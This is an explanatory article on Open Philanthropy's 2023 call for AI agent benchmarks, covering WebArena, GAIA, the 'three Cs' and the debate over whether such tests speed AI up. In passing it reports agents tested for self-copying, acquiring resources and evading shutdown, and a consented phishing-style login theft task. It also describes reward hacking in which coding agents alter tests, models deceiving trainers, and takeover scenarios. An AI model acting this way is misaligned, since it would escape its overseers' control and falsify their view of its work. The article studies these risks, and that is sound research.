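# Open Philanthropy's 2023 call for benchmarks of AI agents

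## What Open Philanthropy asked for in November 2023

In November 2023 Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaking organisation, issued a request for proposals, inviting researchers to apply for money to build benchmarks for AI agents. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring procedure. Open Philanthropy wanted benchmarks that would show how close agents built from large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) had come to doing difficult and important work in the real world. It had granted $25 million by the time it closed the call in July 2024.

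Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017), and changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Coefficient Giving (2025) says it has supported work on AI safety since 2015. In the call, Open Philanthropy worried that future agents might steal or destroy billions of dollars, kill thousands of people or spread bioweapons. It also wanted early warning of agents that could replace people in large professions or greatly speed up AI research. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security, and training people for the field.

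### One task, from instruction to score

Open Philanthropy defined an agent as a language model combined with a program that executes the actions the model selects, using a browser or a terminal where necessary, and relays the results back to it. This program, usually called a scaffold, lets an LLM agent take actions, whereas a chatbot only returns text. The scaffold also stores the history of what the agent has done and seen.

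*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023), for example, provides working copies of four kinds of website: an online shop, a discussion forum modelled on Reddit, a site where programmers share code, and a site for managing an online shop. It includes 812 tasks for agents to perform on these sites. One task is to post a question on the forum asking "whether I need a car in NYC".

The scaffold gives the model this instruction, the current page's address and contents, and the last action. Every button, link and text field on the page has a number. The model outputs one action in a fixed format, such as clicking element 1582, and the scaffold performs it and sends back the resulting page. This repeats as the agent looks for the New York forum, opens the form for a new post, types a question and submits it. It stops when the model signals that the task is finished or reaches a step limit.

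The scoring starts only then. For this task, Zhou and colleagues wrote a short program that finds the newest post and checks that its address lies within the New York forum and that its text contains "a car in NYC". If both checks succeed, the agent gets the point, whatever route it took through the site. This method is easy to run and repeatable, but a little crude, because a sensible post about needing "a vehicle in New York" would fail.

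The tasks, copied websites and checking programs make up a benchmark. The slides for the call's public webinar, *Two new RFPs on the real-world impacts of LLMs*, list the same parts: a suite of tasks, an environment with an interface for the agent, and a scoring procedure.

A new benchmark also needs initial scores, which its creators get by running their own agents, called baseline agents. Zhou and colleagues tried three models. Their best agent used GPT-4, which was OpenAI's strongest model at the time, and completed 14.41% of the tasks. Five computer science graduate students, given a sample of 170 tasks, completed 78.24% and took an average of 110 seconds per task.

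Such a score reflects the whole agent, not just the model. When the prompt told GPT-4 to stop if it believed a task was impossible, it gave up on 54.9% of the feasible tasks. Removing that instruction raised its overall score from 11.70% to 14.41%, an improvement of nearly a quarter. A low baseline score is therefore not necessarily a limit on what a model can do.

### The tests available in 2023

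Agents failed most of the tests that researchers had written for them by 2023. Open Philanthropy still thought the tests were too easy, because it believed a high score would prove too little.

Web browsing was the most common subject. Besides WebArena, *Mind2Web* (Deng, Gu and colleagues, 2023) collected 2,350 tasks on 137 real websites, with saved snapshots of the pages and a record of the clicks and keystrokes a person had used. At each step the agent had to predict the next action, and it earned credit for matching the person's. GPT-4 matched between 26% and 36% of the steps, depending on how unfamiliar the websites were, but got only about one in fifty whole tasks right. This gap is partly because tasks took 7.3 actions on average and a single miss meant failing the whole task. The scoring method may also contribute. Zhou and colleagues objected that comparing an agent's actions with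 a recorded sequence ignores other valid ways of reaching the goal.

*AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tested 27 models in eight environments. Three involved code, with tasks such as counting certain users of a computer through its command line. Two came from existing web tests, one of shopping and one of browsing. The other three were games: a card battle between teams of fish, lateral-thinking puzzles, and a text-based household in which the agent might have to put a pan on the dining table. GPT-4 performed best, but Liu and colleagues judged it not yet usable in practice as an agent.

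*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) appeared on 23 November, about two weeks after the call opened, and Open Philanthropy's page lists it among the designs that would qualify. It contains 466 questions that are simple in concept but tedious to answer. One example is how many patients a particular 2018 acne trial enrolled, according to a US government website (90). Each question has a single short answer, so a program can mark it. People got 92% right and GPT-4 with plugins got 15%. That gap has since narrowed a great deal. The best agent in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) answered 64.8% of the 165 questions whose answers are public.

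Two other projects were closer to what Open Philanthropy wanted. MLAgentBench tested agents on AI research tasks. Open Philanthropy said that most of these tasks required the agent to improve the performance of a smaller model or other software.

The other project came from ARC Evals, a group now called METR that tests models for dangerous abilities. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) examined whether an agent could get money and computing power, copy itself to new machines and adapt to obstacles. The researchers wrote twelve tasks that they considered easier than doing all this in the real world. The easiest was to find a password in a file system. One of the hardest was to steal a student's university login with a deceptive email. The student had consented, and staff intercepted the messages.

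Their four agents completed only the easiest tasks. The attempt at the email theft ran to more than a hundred actions but went wrong near the start, when the agent researched a different person with the same name as the student. It then wrote a personalised invitation based on that research. The agent could produce plausible plans and carry out many single steps, but it could not recover from difficulties.

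Open Philanthropy made three criticisms of this field. Most benchmarks for language models tested chatbots on self-contained questions instead of testing agents. Of the few that did test agents, some used games, and it was unclear how skill at a game related to effects on the real world. Most of the rest used realistic but small tasks on the web or at a command line. Even if the next generation of agents performed every such task perfectly, it would not be obvious how near they were to doing a profession's work or causing a disaster, and people who disagreed about AI beforehand would still disagree. This criticism largely did not apply to the ARC Evals tasks, but there were only twelve of them.

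### What applicants had to offer

Anyone could apply, whether at a university, at a nonprofit or working alone, and there was no deadline. Open Philanthropy would also consider companies if the money went to the specific project. It expected to give between $300,000 and $3 million, including the cost of computing and access to commercial models, for work lasting six months to two years.

In return, a grantee had to produce a suite of tasks and results from at least one baseline agent. In each task, an agent had to pursue an objective by interacting with something outside itself, such as a virtual computer, the internet or people. Open Philanthropy gave the example of an agent told to prepare dinner for four, one of them vegetarian, within a budget and in two hours. The agent would have to order the ingredients online and hire a human to help with the cooking.

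Open Philanthropy excluded projects whose main aim was to build a better agent, tests of a bare model answering prompts, studies of a model's values or fairness, and studies of whether a model can be tricked into obeying a harmful request. It wanted to know how competent agents are when they do not refuse. Kinniment and colleagues had already taken this approach. When a model wrote that it could not complete a task, a human overseer replaced the sentence with one in which the model agreed to make a plan, then let it continue.

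### The three Cs

Open Philanthropy ranked proposals chiefly by what it called the three Cs: construct validity, consequential tasks and a continuous scale.

Construct validity, a term from psychological testing, is how closely a measurement reflects what it is meant to measure. The call gives the example of a survey that asks people how satisfied they are with their lives. Someone unhappy may claim to be satisfied because that is the socially acceptable answer, in which case the survey measures conformity to social norms instead of well-being. Open Philanthropy wanted benchmarks to measure how much LLM agents would affect the world in the near future, so it favoured tasks from real professions or real crimes, in settings as realistic as cost and safety allowed. Applicants could propose games, but they had to argue why the scores would be meaningful outside the game. There is no agreed way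 to infer economic impact from skill at chess, and sceptics and enthusiasts would draw opposite conclusions from the same result.

A task can have high validity and still be trivial, such as cancelling an order in a web shop. Open Philanthropy therefore required the hardest tasks in a suite to be consequential, meaning that a wide range of researchers would expect an agent able to do them to have a massive economic impact or pose massive risks.

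The extreme example came from *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million* (Suleyman, 2023), by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind. He proposed giving an AI system $100,000 and telling it to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The system would have to design a product, deal with manufacturers, negotiate contracts and run the marketing, while a human approved certain steps and signed the papers. Suleyman thought this might be as little as two years away, and that there should probably be a pause before anyone actually built such a system.

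Open Philanthropy asked for at least one task that would take a typical expert, in a fairly common and well-paid profession, a few hours or more. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had set a similar level in its own safety policy, with tasks of roughly two to eight hours. Tasks in existing tests were much shorter. A WebArena task took a student under two minutes, and Mialon and colleagues put their questions at between 6 and 17 minutes. A task of a few hours would be about a hundred times as long as one of WebArena's. Open Philanthropy reserved the right to fund easier suites if too few good proposals arrived.

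Open Philanthropy asked for a continuous scale because scores on several language-model benchmarks had recently jumped from below 10% to above 50%. A benchmark gives little early warning if scores stay near zero until shortly before models can do most of the tasks. Open Philanthropy said it did not know how to prevent such jumps, but offered some ideas.

One suggestion was to give partial credit. Kinniment and colleagues had marked each attempt as complete, partially complete or not complete, which is coarse for a run of a hundred actions. An expert could instead rate from 0 to 100 how far the agent got. A human could also step in whenever the agent got stuck, with the number of rescues as the score, or the agent could start with part of the work already done. Open Philanthropy also suggested adding easier tasks leading up to the hardest one. A suite might range from changing one feature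 in a small program to reorganising a large one, or it might test each part of the email theft separately (researching the target, writing the message and copying the login page). Another suggestion was to choose tasks with a natural quantity to measure, as MLAgentBench did, since a better agent can usually improve the performance of the software it is working on a little more.

*Two new RFPs on the real-world impacts of LLMs* used GAIA's three levels of difficulty as its example. GPT-4 with tools scored up to 30% on the easiest level and zero on the hardest. These scores measure the agent's current ability, but the zero doesn't show how close it is to succeeding at the hardest level.

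### What Open Philanthropy would give up

Benchmark builders usually want a test that is cheap to run, can be scored automatically, gives the same result each time and has many tasks. Open Philanthropy liked all of these properties but was willing to give up any of them for the three Cs, because it expected the two sets of goals to conflict.

Open Philanthropy would accept single tasks that ran for hours or cost hundreds or thousands of dollars per attempt. It would also accept human judges, since some questions can hardly be scored any other way. *Two new RFPs on the real-world impacts of LLMs* points out that whether an AI system has overtaken call-centre staff depends on what customers prefer. Nor did tasks have to be exactly reproducible, since those that involve live websites or living people will not unfold the same way twice. Zhou and colleagues had instead kept their tasks reproducible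 by hosting their own copies of websites and resetting them to the same starting state.

The number of tasks was perhaps the largest concession. WebArena had 812, but Open Philanthropy said that ten or twenty would do. In a suite of twenty tasks marked right or wrong, one lucky success raises the score by five percentage points, and in a suite of ten it raises it by ten. A small suite of hard tasks is thus likely to produce the jumpy scores that the third C was supposed to prevent, unless the partial credit works well. The call left applicants to decide how to balance a small suite of hard tasks against smooth scores.

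### From draft to closure

Ajeya Cotra, who according to 80,000 Hours led Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety grantmaking in 2024, wrote the first plan, which was four pages long, in late July and early August 2023. In September, Cotra surveyed people who worked on the risks of AI about whether the project would do more harm than good. The plan then covered every kind of evidence about what language models can do, and it was later split into two calls. *Two New Requests for Proposals* (Cotra, 2023) announced both on 10 November, and a webinar for applicants followed on 29 November.

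The companion call was for evidence other than agent benchmarks. Its *Request for Proposals* suggested randomised trials of whether AI tools make people more productive, polls on how the public uses them, interviews with companies that deploy agents, and forecasts by experts. This call was looser than the benchmark call, and Open Philanthropy warned that it was more likely to reject proposals made under it. It steered anyone with a suitable idea towards the benchmark call instead. Open Philanthropy closed the companion call on 3 May 2024 after granting $2 million, part of which paid for a panel of experts to forecast AI's abilities and economic effects.

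The benchmark call stayed open until 26 July 2024 and paid out more than twelve times as much. In February 2025, Open Philanthropy opened a successor call on evaluating AI capabilities more generally.

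## The argument that better measurement was worth some acceleration

When Cotra sent out her survey in September 2023, she wrote that she expected work on the benchmarks "to shorten timelines to superhuman AI". *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs* (Cotra, 2023) gives two reasons. A benchmark might reveal a commercial use for agents and attract investment. It might also help researchers improve their systems faster by letting them see which changes to a model or its training had worked. Cotra thought that bringing powerful AI forward was bad, other things being equal, because nobody was ready for it, but that knowing what agents could do was worth more than the lost time.

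### Experts who agreed on scores and disagreed on risk

Some researchers and leading AI companies expected agents to outperform human professionals at virtually all tasks within five to twenty years. Open Philanthropy cited a paper by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others that urged people to take this possibility seriously. Sceptics replied that narrow tests and anecdotes made language models look far more capable than they were. They expected a modest effect on a few sectors before progress reached fundamental limits. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, one of the sceptics, held that a system trained on language alone would never come close to human intelligence.

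Experts disagreed about how capable AI agents would soon become, and the right policy depended on that forecast, as Coefficient Giving also argued in the companion call. A capable agent could, for example, steal someone's identity without human help. If the worried experts were right, companies and governments needed strong precautions within years, but if the sceptics were right, those precautions would mostly be a waste.

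Open Philanthropy drew its evidence that existing benchmarks could not settle the matter from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, ran the tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were either experts on particular risks or "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. They estimated the chances of various disasters, answered dozens of shorter-run questions, and could earn money by persuading one another. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, as 6% among the experts and 1% among the superforecasters. The two groups disagreed most about AI, and few people changed their minds.

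The institute compared the forecasters who were most and least concerned about AI and found surprisingly high agreement on 45 shorter-run indicators. Open Philanthropy pointed to the benchmarks among them, such as MATH (competition mathematics problems) and MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects), for which the two groups had made the same forecasts. Since both groups had predicted that MMLU scores would rise, a rise would do little to show which group was right. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) also found that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future.

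Scores on MMLU and MATH rose faster than either experts or superforecasters had thought likely. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, experts had given a 25% chance to the result that models reached on MMLU, and superforecasters 7.2%. For MATH the figures were 21.4% and 9.3%. The two groups therefore differed about benchmarks, though they don't correspond exactly to the worried and the sceptical. The institute also found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the short-run questions and their views on long-term risk, so knowing who was right about MMLU is little help in deciding whom to believe about extinction.

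Open Philanthropy hoped that harder and more realistic tests would do better. It cited a follow-up study it had funded as preliminary evidence that such tests can change people's minds. For *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, who spent eight weeks in April and May 2023 looking for events before 2030 that would change their opinions. The median sceptic's estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the median worried participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said that the arguments in the study were not what had changed their estimates.

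The best question for bringing the groups together was whether METR or a similar body would test an AI agent by 2030 and find that it could copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, discussed the answers with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The sceptics gave such a finding about a 1% chance, but said it would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%. Without such a finding, the worried group would become less worried, because years of progress would have passed without the ability appearing. Overall, Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer would close about 5% of the gap, shrinking it from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

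The study is fairly weak support for the call. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments and said that a real demonstration would move them, as Open Philanthropy hoped. But even a tenfold rise in their estimates of extinction risk would leave them far below the worried group. Questions about AI's near-term economic effects, and about progress in many of its abilities, were also poor at moving both sides. The study therefore supports testing dangerous abilities more than testing office work, and the call asked for both. However, Open Philanthropy mainly wanted experts to agree on what agents would be able to do in the next few years, which should be easier than agreeing on the risk of extinction by 2100.

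### From a score to a precaution

Open Philanthropy hoped that high scores would make sceptics much more open to the idea that agents would soon automate large parts of important professions or cause a catastrophe, and that low scores would reassure worried experts for now. Policymakers could rely on the resulting consensus when setting safety and security requirements, and everyone would have some notice before agents became dangerous.

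Cotra wrote of "a regime of precautions gated to capabilities", in which the strictness of the requirements would depend on what the systems could do. A company might, for example, have to pay to guard a model closely against theft only once agents built on it could carry out a serious cyberattack. People who disagree about how soon such a model will exist could still accept this rule. A sceptic who thinks nobody will build one for decades loses little by agreeing to strict treatment of it. But the rule needs a test of whether a model has reached that capability.

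This could go wrong in several ways. Experts might disagree about what a high score means, which Open Philanthropy designed the three Cs largely to prevent. Agents might also master the tasks too soon for the benchmark to be much use. When Open Philanthropy opened its successor call in 2025, some relevant benchmarks were already at or near saturation, the point at which scores are too high to distinguish between systems. It still considered more demanding tests of agents urgent. Even if the warning came in time, nobody might have a workable plan for responding to it, as Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute feared in his reply to Cotra.

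### Why information might help caution more than speed

Paul Christiano defended this kind of measurement at greater length in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (Christiano, 2023), published in July 2023, a few months before the call. At the time, he ran the Alignment Research Center, the parent organisation of ARC Evals, and ARC Evals staff had asked him to publish his views. He also commented on a draft of the call. Cotra ruled ARC Evals ineligible because she is married to Christiano.

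Christiano wanted researchers to publish tasks for agents, the agents' results, and descriptions of the agents' strengths and weaknesses. He was even willing for them to publish small improvements in agent design when these were hard to separate from the results. The call required much the same of its grantees.

Christiano began with the harm that ignorance about AI systems can do. A company that underestimates its own model will probably spend too little on protecting it. Even a careful company can fail if it wrongly assumes, say, that the model cannot tell a test from real use. Governments respond to dangerous abilities, but unless something dramatic happens, such as an AI system taking over a data centre, someone has to tell them about those abilities. Clear evidence also makes reckless policies harder to defend. Christiano thought that most of the risk over the next few years came from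 the possibility of surprise, and that a realistic improvement in understanding could cut the risk by "tens of percent".

Christiano accepted that the same information could speed AI up, both by attracting investors who had underestimated the models and by helping researchers. But he expected this effect to be smaller, mainly because people who work with language models every day already have a good sense of what they can do, and so learn less from a published result than an official or a scientist in another field would. The people pushing AI forward fastest would therefore react least to it. They were also already pushing so hard that they were limited by shortages of computing power, money and trained scientists, so another enthusiast would add relatively little. He thought that governments and companies were more sensitive to clarity and consensus when they decided on precautions.

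Christiano also doubted that silence would keep useful ideas from spreading. Within two months of the release of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, several people had independently discovered chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. AutoGPT, a program that sets a model to work on a goal step by step, became popular before it worked well. Christiano attributed most recent progress to larger and more efficient models, which did not require anyone to know in detail what the models could do.

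One commenter on the essay questioned this part of the argument by asking what people would have built anyway. If somebody is about to release a dangerous agent, testing a similar one first under controlled conditions is clearly an improvement. The benefit is doubtful if the testers build a better agent than anyone else would have attempted, or build it much sooner. Nobody can be sure beforehand which case applies. Open Philanthropy partly addressed this by refusing to fund projects whose main aim was a better agent, but it still had to pay for baseline agents good enough to give meaningful scores.

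Another commenter worried that AI companies would compete for the best result on ARC Evals' tasks. If so, the people most able to speed up AI would be paying close attention to the results after all. The commenter suggested publishing only the best performance on each task, without saying which model achieved it. ARC Evals had done something similar by reporting how many agents completed each task. Leaving out model names is harder for an ordinary benchmark, because people use benchmarks to compare systems.

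Christiano guessed that, overall, the benefits of sharing information were 5 to 10 times as large as the harms of acceleration. He called this "a wild guess" and did not derive it from any calculation. If he had overestimated the benefits threefold, they would still be about 1.7 to 3.3 times as large as the harms. But nearly all of the benefits depend on companies and governments acting on what they learn, so anyone who doubts they will has reason to cut the estimate by much more than a factor of three.

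### Days now and days later

Christiano had another reason to worry less about acceleration, specific to agents. In 2023 companies were investing billions of dollars in larger language models. If they were investing only millions in turning those models into good agents, many cheap improvements would go unmade, and AI's abilities could jump once somebody paid for them. Christiano called this reserve of easy progress an "overhang". Using it up early makes agents better now but slows later progress, because there is less left to gain.

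He put rough numbers on this. If better agents speed AI up by one day now, he guessed, the world gets half a day back later. He also guessed that an extra day while AI systems are very powerful is worth about two days in 2023. Half a day at double value is worth one day, which exactly cancels the day lost. Christiano was sympathetic to estimates of the time returned that ranged from 0 to 0.9 days, and the answer changes a good deal over that range:

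| Days returned later | Change in total time before powerful AI | Change in value, counting later days double |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 day less | loss of 1 day |
| 0.5 | half a day less | no change |
| 0.9 | a tenth of a day less | gain of 0.8 days |

In general, if the world gets back *r* days for each day lost, and each is worth *v* of today's days, the net value is *rv* − 1. Powerful AI arrives sooner in every row of the table. The argument is that losing some time can be worthwhile if more of the remaining time comes when people can use it better.

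Christiano valued later days more for two reasons. He expected that once AI became visibly risky, far more people would work on the risks, and they could study failures in systems much closer to the dangerous ones. He also thought that politicians respond mainly to what AI can already do. He believed one extra day for policy work in 2023 was worth much more than two extra days a few years earlier, and he expected the value of a day to double several more times. He considered the objection that a small number of altruists do most of the useful policy research and would do it in any case, but did not find it very plausible. Both the amount and the quality of such research had grown.

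Because Christiano's central guesses give a net effect of exactly zero, a small change in either one produces a gain or a loss. The middle row becomes a gain of half a day if a later day is worth three of today's, and a loss of half a day if it is worth only one. Christiano was therefore ambivalent about speeding agents up, and he strongly discouraged anyone from doing it deliberately for the sake of safety.

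The time returned is the more doubtful of the two numbers. Its average across all kinds of AI progress has to be zero, because if everything in AI happened a day earlier, powerful AI would arrive exactly a day earlier and no time would be returned. Christiano thought that neglected areas are above this average, because investment in them can still grow easily, and that computing hardware is well below it. His estimate of half a day therefore depends on agents having been neglected in 2023, and it would have become less plausible as investment in them grew.

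A commenter objected that early work on agents also teaches people how to build them. When stronger models arrive, developers with that experience will be able to get more out of them. If this effect is large enough, the time returned is negative. At −0.1, for example, speeding agents up by one day would lose the equivalent of 1.2 days in value. The commenter conceded that developers who started later would have better models to learn with and would catch up faster. Christiano had heard similar claims about momentum and admitted that the question was not straightforward, but he thought the previous ten years of AI suggested the opposite.

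Christiano gave the example of a world where people had trained GPT-4 in 2012 for $250 million, using more researchers and a larger number of worse computers. He thought this world would have been safer because spending could not have grown much further, so later progress would have been slower and easier to regulate. The example illustrates his reasoning well, but it is not evidence that agents work the same way.

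Another reader pointed out that the arithmetic assumes there will be a later period in which to use the returned time. If the next large jump in ability has a real chance of being catastrophic, a day before it may be worth more than a day after it.

### Whether people could follow what agents do

Christiano also thought that agents were an unusually safe way to build powerful AI. In an agent like AutoGPT, a person reading along would understand and approve of each step. If such agents work well, they can reach a given level of usefulness with a weaker underlying model. Christiano expected this to make the model less likely to learn to deceive the people training it, because he linked that danger to the model's complexity.

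Christiano also expected it to reduce reward hacking, in which a system games a measure of success instead of doing what the measure is supposed to reflect. A coding agent might alter the tests that check its program instead of fixing the program. This is a danger when developers train a system towards a measurable goal, but Christiano's agents had no such goal and took whatever step a person would probably rate highly. He wrote that agents might reach "human-level usefulness before we start seeing any serious form of reward hacking".

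A critic in the comments doubted that agents would keep working this way. The critic wrote that AutoGPT did not really work and that the fastest way to build good agents was probably to train them end to end, which means setting whole tasks in complicated environments and rewarding success without specifying the steps. The critic considered this among the worst ways to build AI because people would find the result hard to inspect or control, and also predicted that models' written reasoning would become a less faithful guide to how they reach their answers. Christiano replied that models got their useful abilities from imitating human steps and that end-to-end training would make "at most marginal differences", and he offered to bet on it.

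The critic's forecast has held up better. By 2025 developers were using reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to train agents on whole programming tasks and other long pieces of work. Christiano had expected this kind of training to matter little, but it made the agents far more useful. It also gave them the kind of measurable goal he had hoped to do without, and reward hacking, including the altering of tests, became a familiar problem in 2025 and 2026. This happened while agents were still well short of people at much ordinary work, which was earlier than Christiano had expected. It is debatable whether cheating on a programming test is "serious" in his sense, since he was mainly concerned with AI systems taking over.

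Reward hacking also makes benchmark scores harder to interpret. An agent that tampers with the scoring program can earn points for a task it cannot do, so researchers have to check how the agent earned them.

This weakens Christiano's claim that better agents are good for safety, but much of his case for measuring them still holds. He wrote in the comments that one could accept sharing information about agents either because information about AI's abilities is valuable in general or because certain improvements in agents are welcome, and that either reason was enough. Even the critic of end-to-end training thought that sharing information about what language models can do was probably good overall.

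## The argument that the benchmarks would do harm or little good

Christiano remarked in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* that opponents of sharing such information had mostly not set out their arguments. The call's critics never wrote a full case either; their objections are scattered across survey answers, comment threads and short posts, and at least one critic thought the call was probably a good idea anyway. The critics worried that benchmarks would speed up AI, that the results would falsely reassure people or warn them to no effect, and that nobody could measure agents properly without also improving them.

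### Scores that attract money and guide research

Cotra's two routes to acceleration were new investment and faster research. Investors need only a published score. From a high MMLU score, they can learn that a model is good at answering academic questions, but not what anyone would pay to use it. If agents can do half of a set of tasks that each take an accountant four hours, an investor can use accountants' wages to start estimating what the agents' work is worth. Open Philanthropy wanted scores that experts could use to judge the economic impact of agents, and investors can use the same scores to make that judgment.

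*Measuring is not enough anymore* makes this complaint about METR's time-horizon graph, which plots the length of tasks AI agents can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. A famous venture capital firm had cited the graph as the most solid basis for investing more in AI. The post compares AI risk to a tragedy of the commons, in which AI companies, investors and suppliers gain from automating labour while everyone else bears the existential risk and the job losses. It concludes that the graph is currently more useful to the industry than to the public, and so does net harm insofar as the two are in a power struggle. Christiano had expected outsiders to learn more from published results than the people building AI would, but investors are often outsiders too.

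Researchers would use the benchmarks to improve agents. Someone who changes a model or its training has to find out whether the change helped. If two versions of an agent both fail all twenty tasks in a suite, the researcher can't tell which is better. But if experts give partial credit and the versions average 12 and 17 out of 100, the researcher can keep the better one and try again. Open Philanthropy asked for a continuous scale to give the world early warning, but the scale would also give developers feedback before their agents can complete any of the tasks.

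The rest of the three Cs also make a benchmark a better capability target, which is a benchmark whose score developers try to raise. An agent that improves at realistic professional work is worth money, whereas one trained to win a card game may be good only at cards. Hard tasks also take longer to saturate, so they can guide research after easier tests have stopped being useful. But Open Philanthropy was willing to accept tasks that cost thousands of dollars per attempt or needed human judges, and such tasks poorly suit a training process that makes many thousands of attempts.

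Developers may not even need the tasks themselves. Most of the tasks behind METR's graph come from a collection called HCAST, whose published appendix describes each task. *How to game the METR plot* points out that a company could use these descriptions to generate similar tasks artificially, or pay data vendors to write them, and add them to its training data.

Christiano thought the benefits outweighed the harm of acceleration, and he also believed that people exaggerated that harm. Progress in AI depends on hardware, money, trained researchers, commercial demand and the quality of ideas, so most single influences on it cannot be very large. When he added up the effects that the most worried people attributed to each new idea, product or burst of publicity, they seemed to explain "way more than 100% of the variance" in the pace of progress.

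This is a good reason to doubt that any one benchmark matters much, but it does not address a distinction that critics drew in a later forum discussion of public tests of agents. One commenter thought that capability tests were probably harmful unless the testers made sure that AI companies never had direct access to them. Another asked whether people should then suppress information about what AI can do. The first commenter replied that sharing information was fine in itself, but that giving companies a test they could easily run repeatedly was dangerous. Christiano had defended publishing tasks and results together, but one can accept his argument for publishing the results and still want to keep the tasks private.

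Open Philanthropy responded briefly to the objection about acceleration. It wrote in the call that the risks, "while real, were outweighed by the benefits", and referred readers to Cotra's survey, in which most respondents favoured going ahead. The webinar slides, *Two new RFPs on the real-world impacts of LLMs*, add that grantees could withhold some benchmarks. Neither the call nor the slides discuss whether the three Cs would make the benchmarks better targets. In its 2025 successor call, Open Philanthropy offered to fund guidance on "avoiding turning dangerous capabilities into optimization targets", so it evidently did not think the problem was solved.

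If no developer trained on the tasks, the risk that the benchmarks would speed up research would be smaller, but it would remain because a team could still use scores to choose between two designs. The risk that the benchmarks would attract investment would hardly change.

### False reassurance, and no plan for an alarm

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, was less concerned with acceleration in his survey answer. "I'd feel better about this if I expected it to help more," he wrote. He chose "No idea" when Cotra asked whether the call would be good or bad overall.

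Soares thought there was a good chance that tests would not adequately measure the real issues and would create a false sense of security. Even if the tests did measure those issues, he thought there would not really be anything to do about the results. He still considered some visibility into AI's abilities more or less necessary, and thought measuring them could help if done well and hurt if done poorly. He could not yet tell whether the call would help or hurt.

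These doubts compound, because a benchmark reduces risk only if it measures the right thing, people act on the result, and the action works. Soares gave no probabilities, but if each step independently had a 50% chance of success, all three would succeed one time in eight. Dividing the benefits in Christiano's estimate by eight would reduce them from 5 to 10 times the harm to about 0.6 to 1.25 times. Christiano's guess presumably already allowed for some failures, so the proper discount would be smaller. But the calculation shows how someone could agree with him about acceleration and still see little point in the call.

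Soares expected one of two responses once dangerous abilities appeared. Developers might carry on regardless, perhaps training their systems against the tools meant to reveal problems, which could remove the warning signs without removing the danger. Or people might realise that they were in deep trouble, slow down drastically and look for another route, such as whole-brain emulation (running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer) or a very different way of building AI. He would rather have put the effort into imposing hard limits on the current kind of AI straight away and starting work on the alternatives. Because the limits would hold back the largest AI projects, the alternatives would have to compete only with what individuals could do on home computers.

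Soares explained this position further in MIRI's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023), published ten days before the call opened. AI companies were building stronger systems by default and naming, often vaguely, the conditions under which they would stop. He wanted each company to promise instead not to build anything stronger unless it really needed to, and to say in advance what would count as needing to. He wanted governments to limit the computing power and capabilities of AI systems, track chips, stop the development of better ones, and have independent actuaries assess the risk from each company. His main goal was an indefinite pause on progress towards AI smarter than people.

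Tests of agents could help governments decide where to set a limit under Soares's policy and check whether companies were respecting it. A company that reached the limit would have to stop. The same benchmark could serve Cotra's regime of precautions, but there the company could continue once it had met stricter requirements. Soares told Cotra that he did not expect people to use the tests to support a policy like his.

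Soares also described a scenario for which he saw no plan, in which the tests start to detect dangerous abilities, the leading companies announce that they cannot safely go on, and small research groups turn out to be not far behind. "What then?" he asked. A pause by the leaders would gain only the time the others needed to catch up, and the risks might take far longer to fix.

In the same piece, though, Soares called evaluations "at least harmless", which is hard to reconcile with his telling Cotra that they could do harm. He also wrote that their main value was that they might make the need for a shutdown obvious sooner. That is close to Cotra's reason for wanting them, except that she did not assume a shutdown would be the right response.

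A reader of the published survey asked Cotra what she thought of Soares's answer, apparently without getting a reply. She came closest to answering later, in her interview with 80,000 Hours, when Rob Wiblin asked what society should do if it learned that AI had taken over most AI research. Cotra wanted to move as much AI labour as possible from building better AI to protecting people from it, including from an AI takeover. She thought society might have 6 to 18 months before AI became vastly more capable than people. She acknowledged that a leading company would not want to do this alone, because a rival could overtake it. She hoped that a clear alarm would make an agreement possible. Her plan therefore depends on solving the problem that Soares had raised about the groups just behind.

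Cotra also shared part of his doubt about measurement. She did not think "that just benchmarks alone will actually lead anyone to sound the alarm", because models keep saturating them and researchers keep writing harder ones. Even a perfect score on all the current benchmarks would not have convinced her that an AI system could take over the world. She preferred to watch whether AI companies were making discoveries faster, which she called a very late but very clear signal.

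Open Philanthropy made similar admissions in 2025. It worried that evaluation was not mature enough for the role governments and companies were giving it, and it listed as an open question how to be confident that a high score justified action. There was more of a plan by then than in 2023, because 16 companies had signed safety commitments at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Open Philanthropy cited these as an example of growing interest in "if-then commitments", in which a developer agrees, for instance, to pause training at a certain threshold until safeguards are in place. Such commitments resolve Soares's objection only if the safeguards can be built in time.

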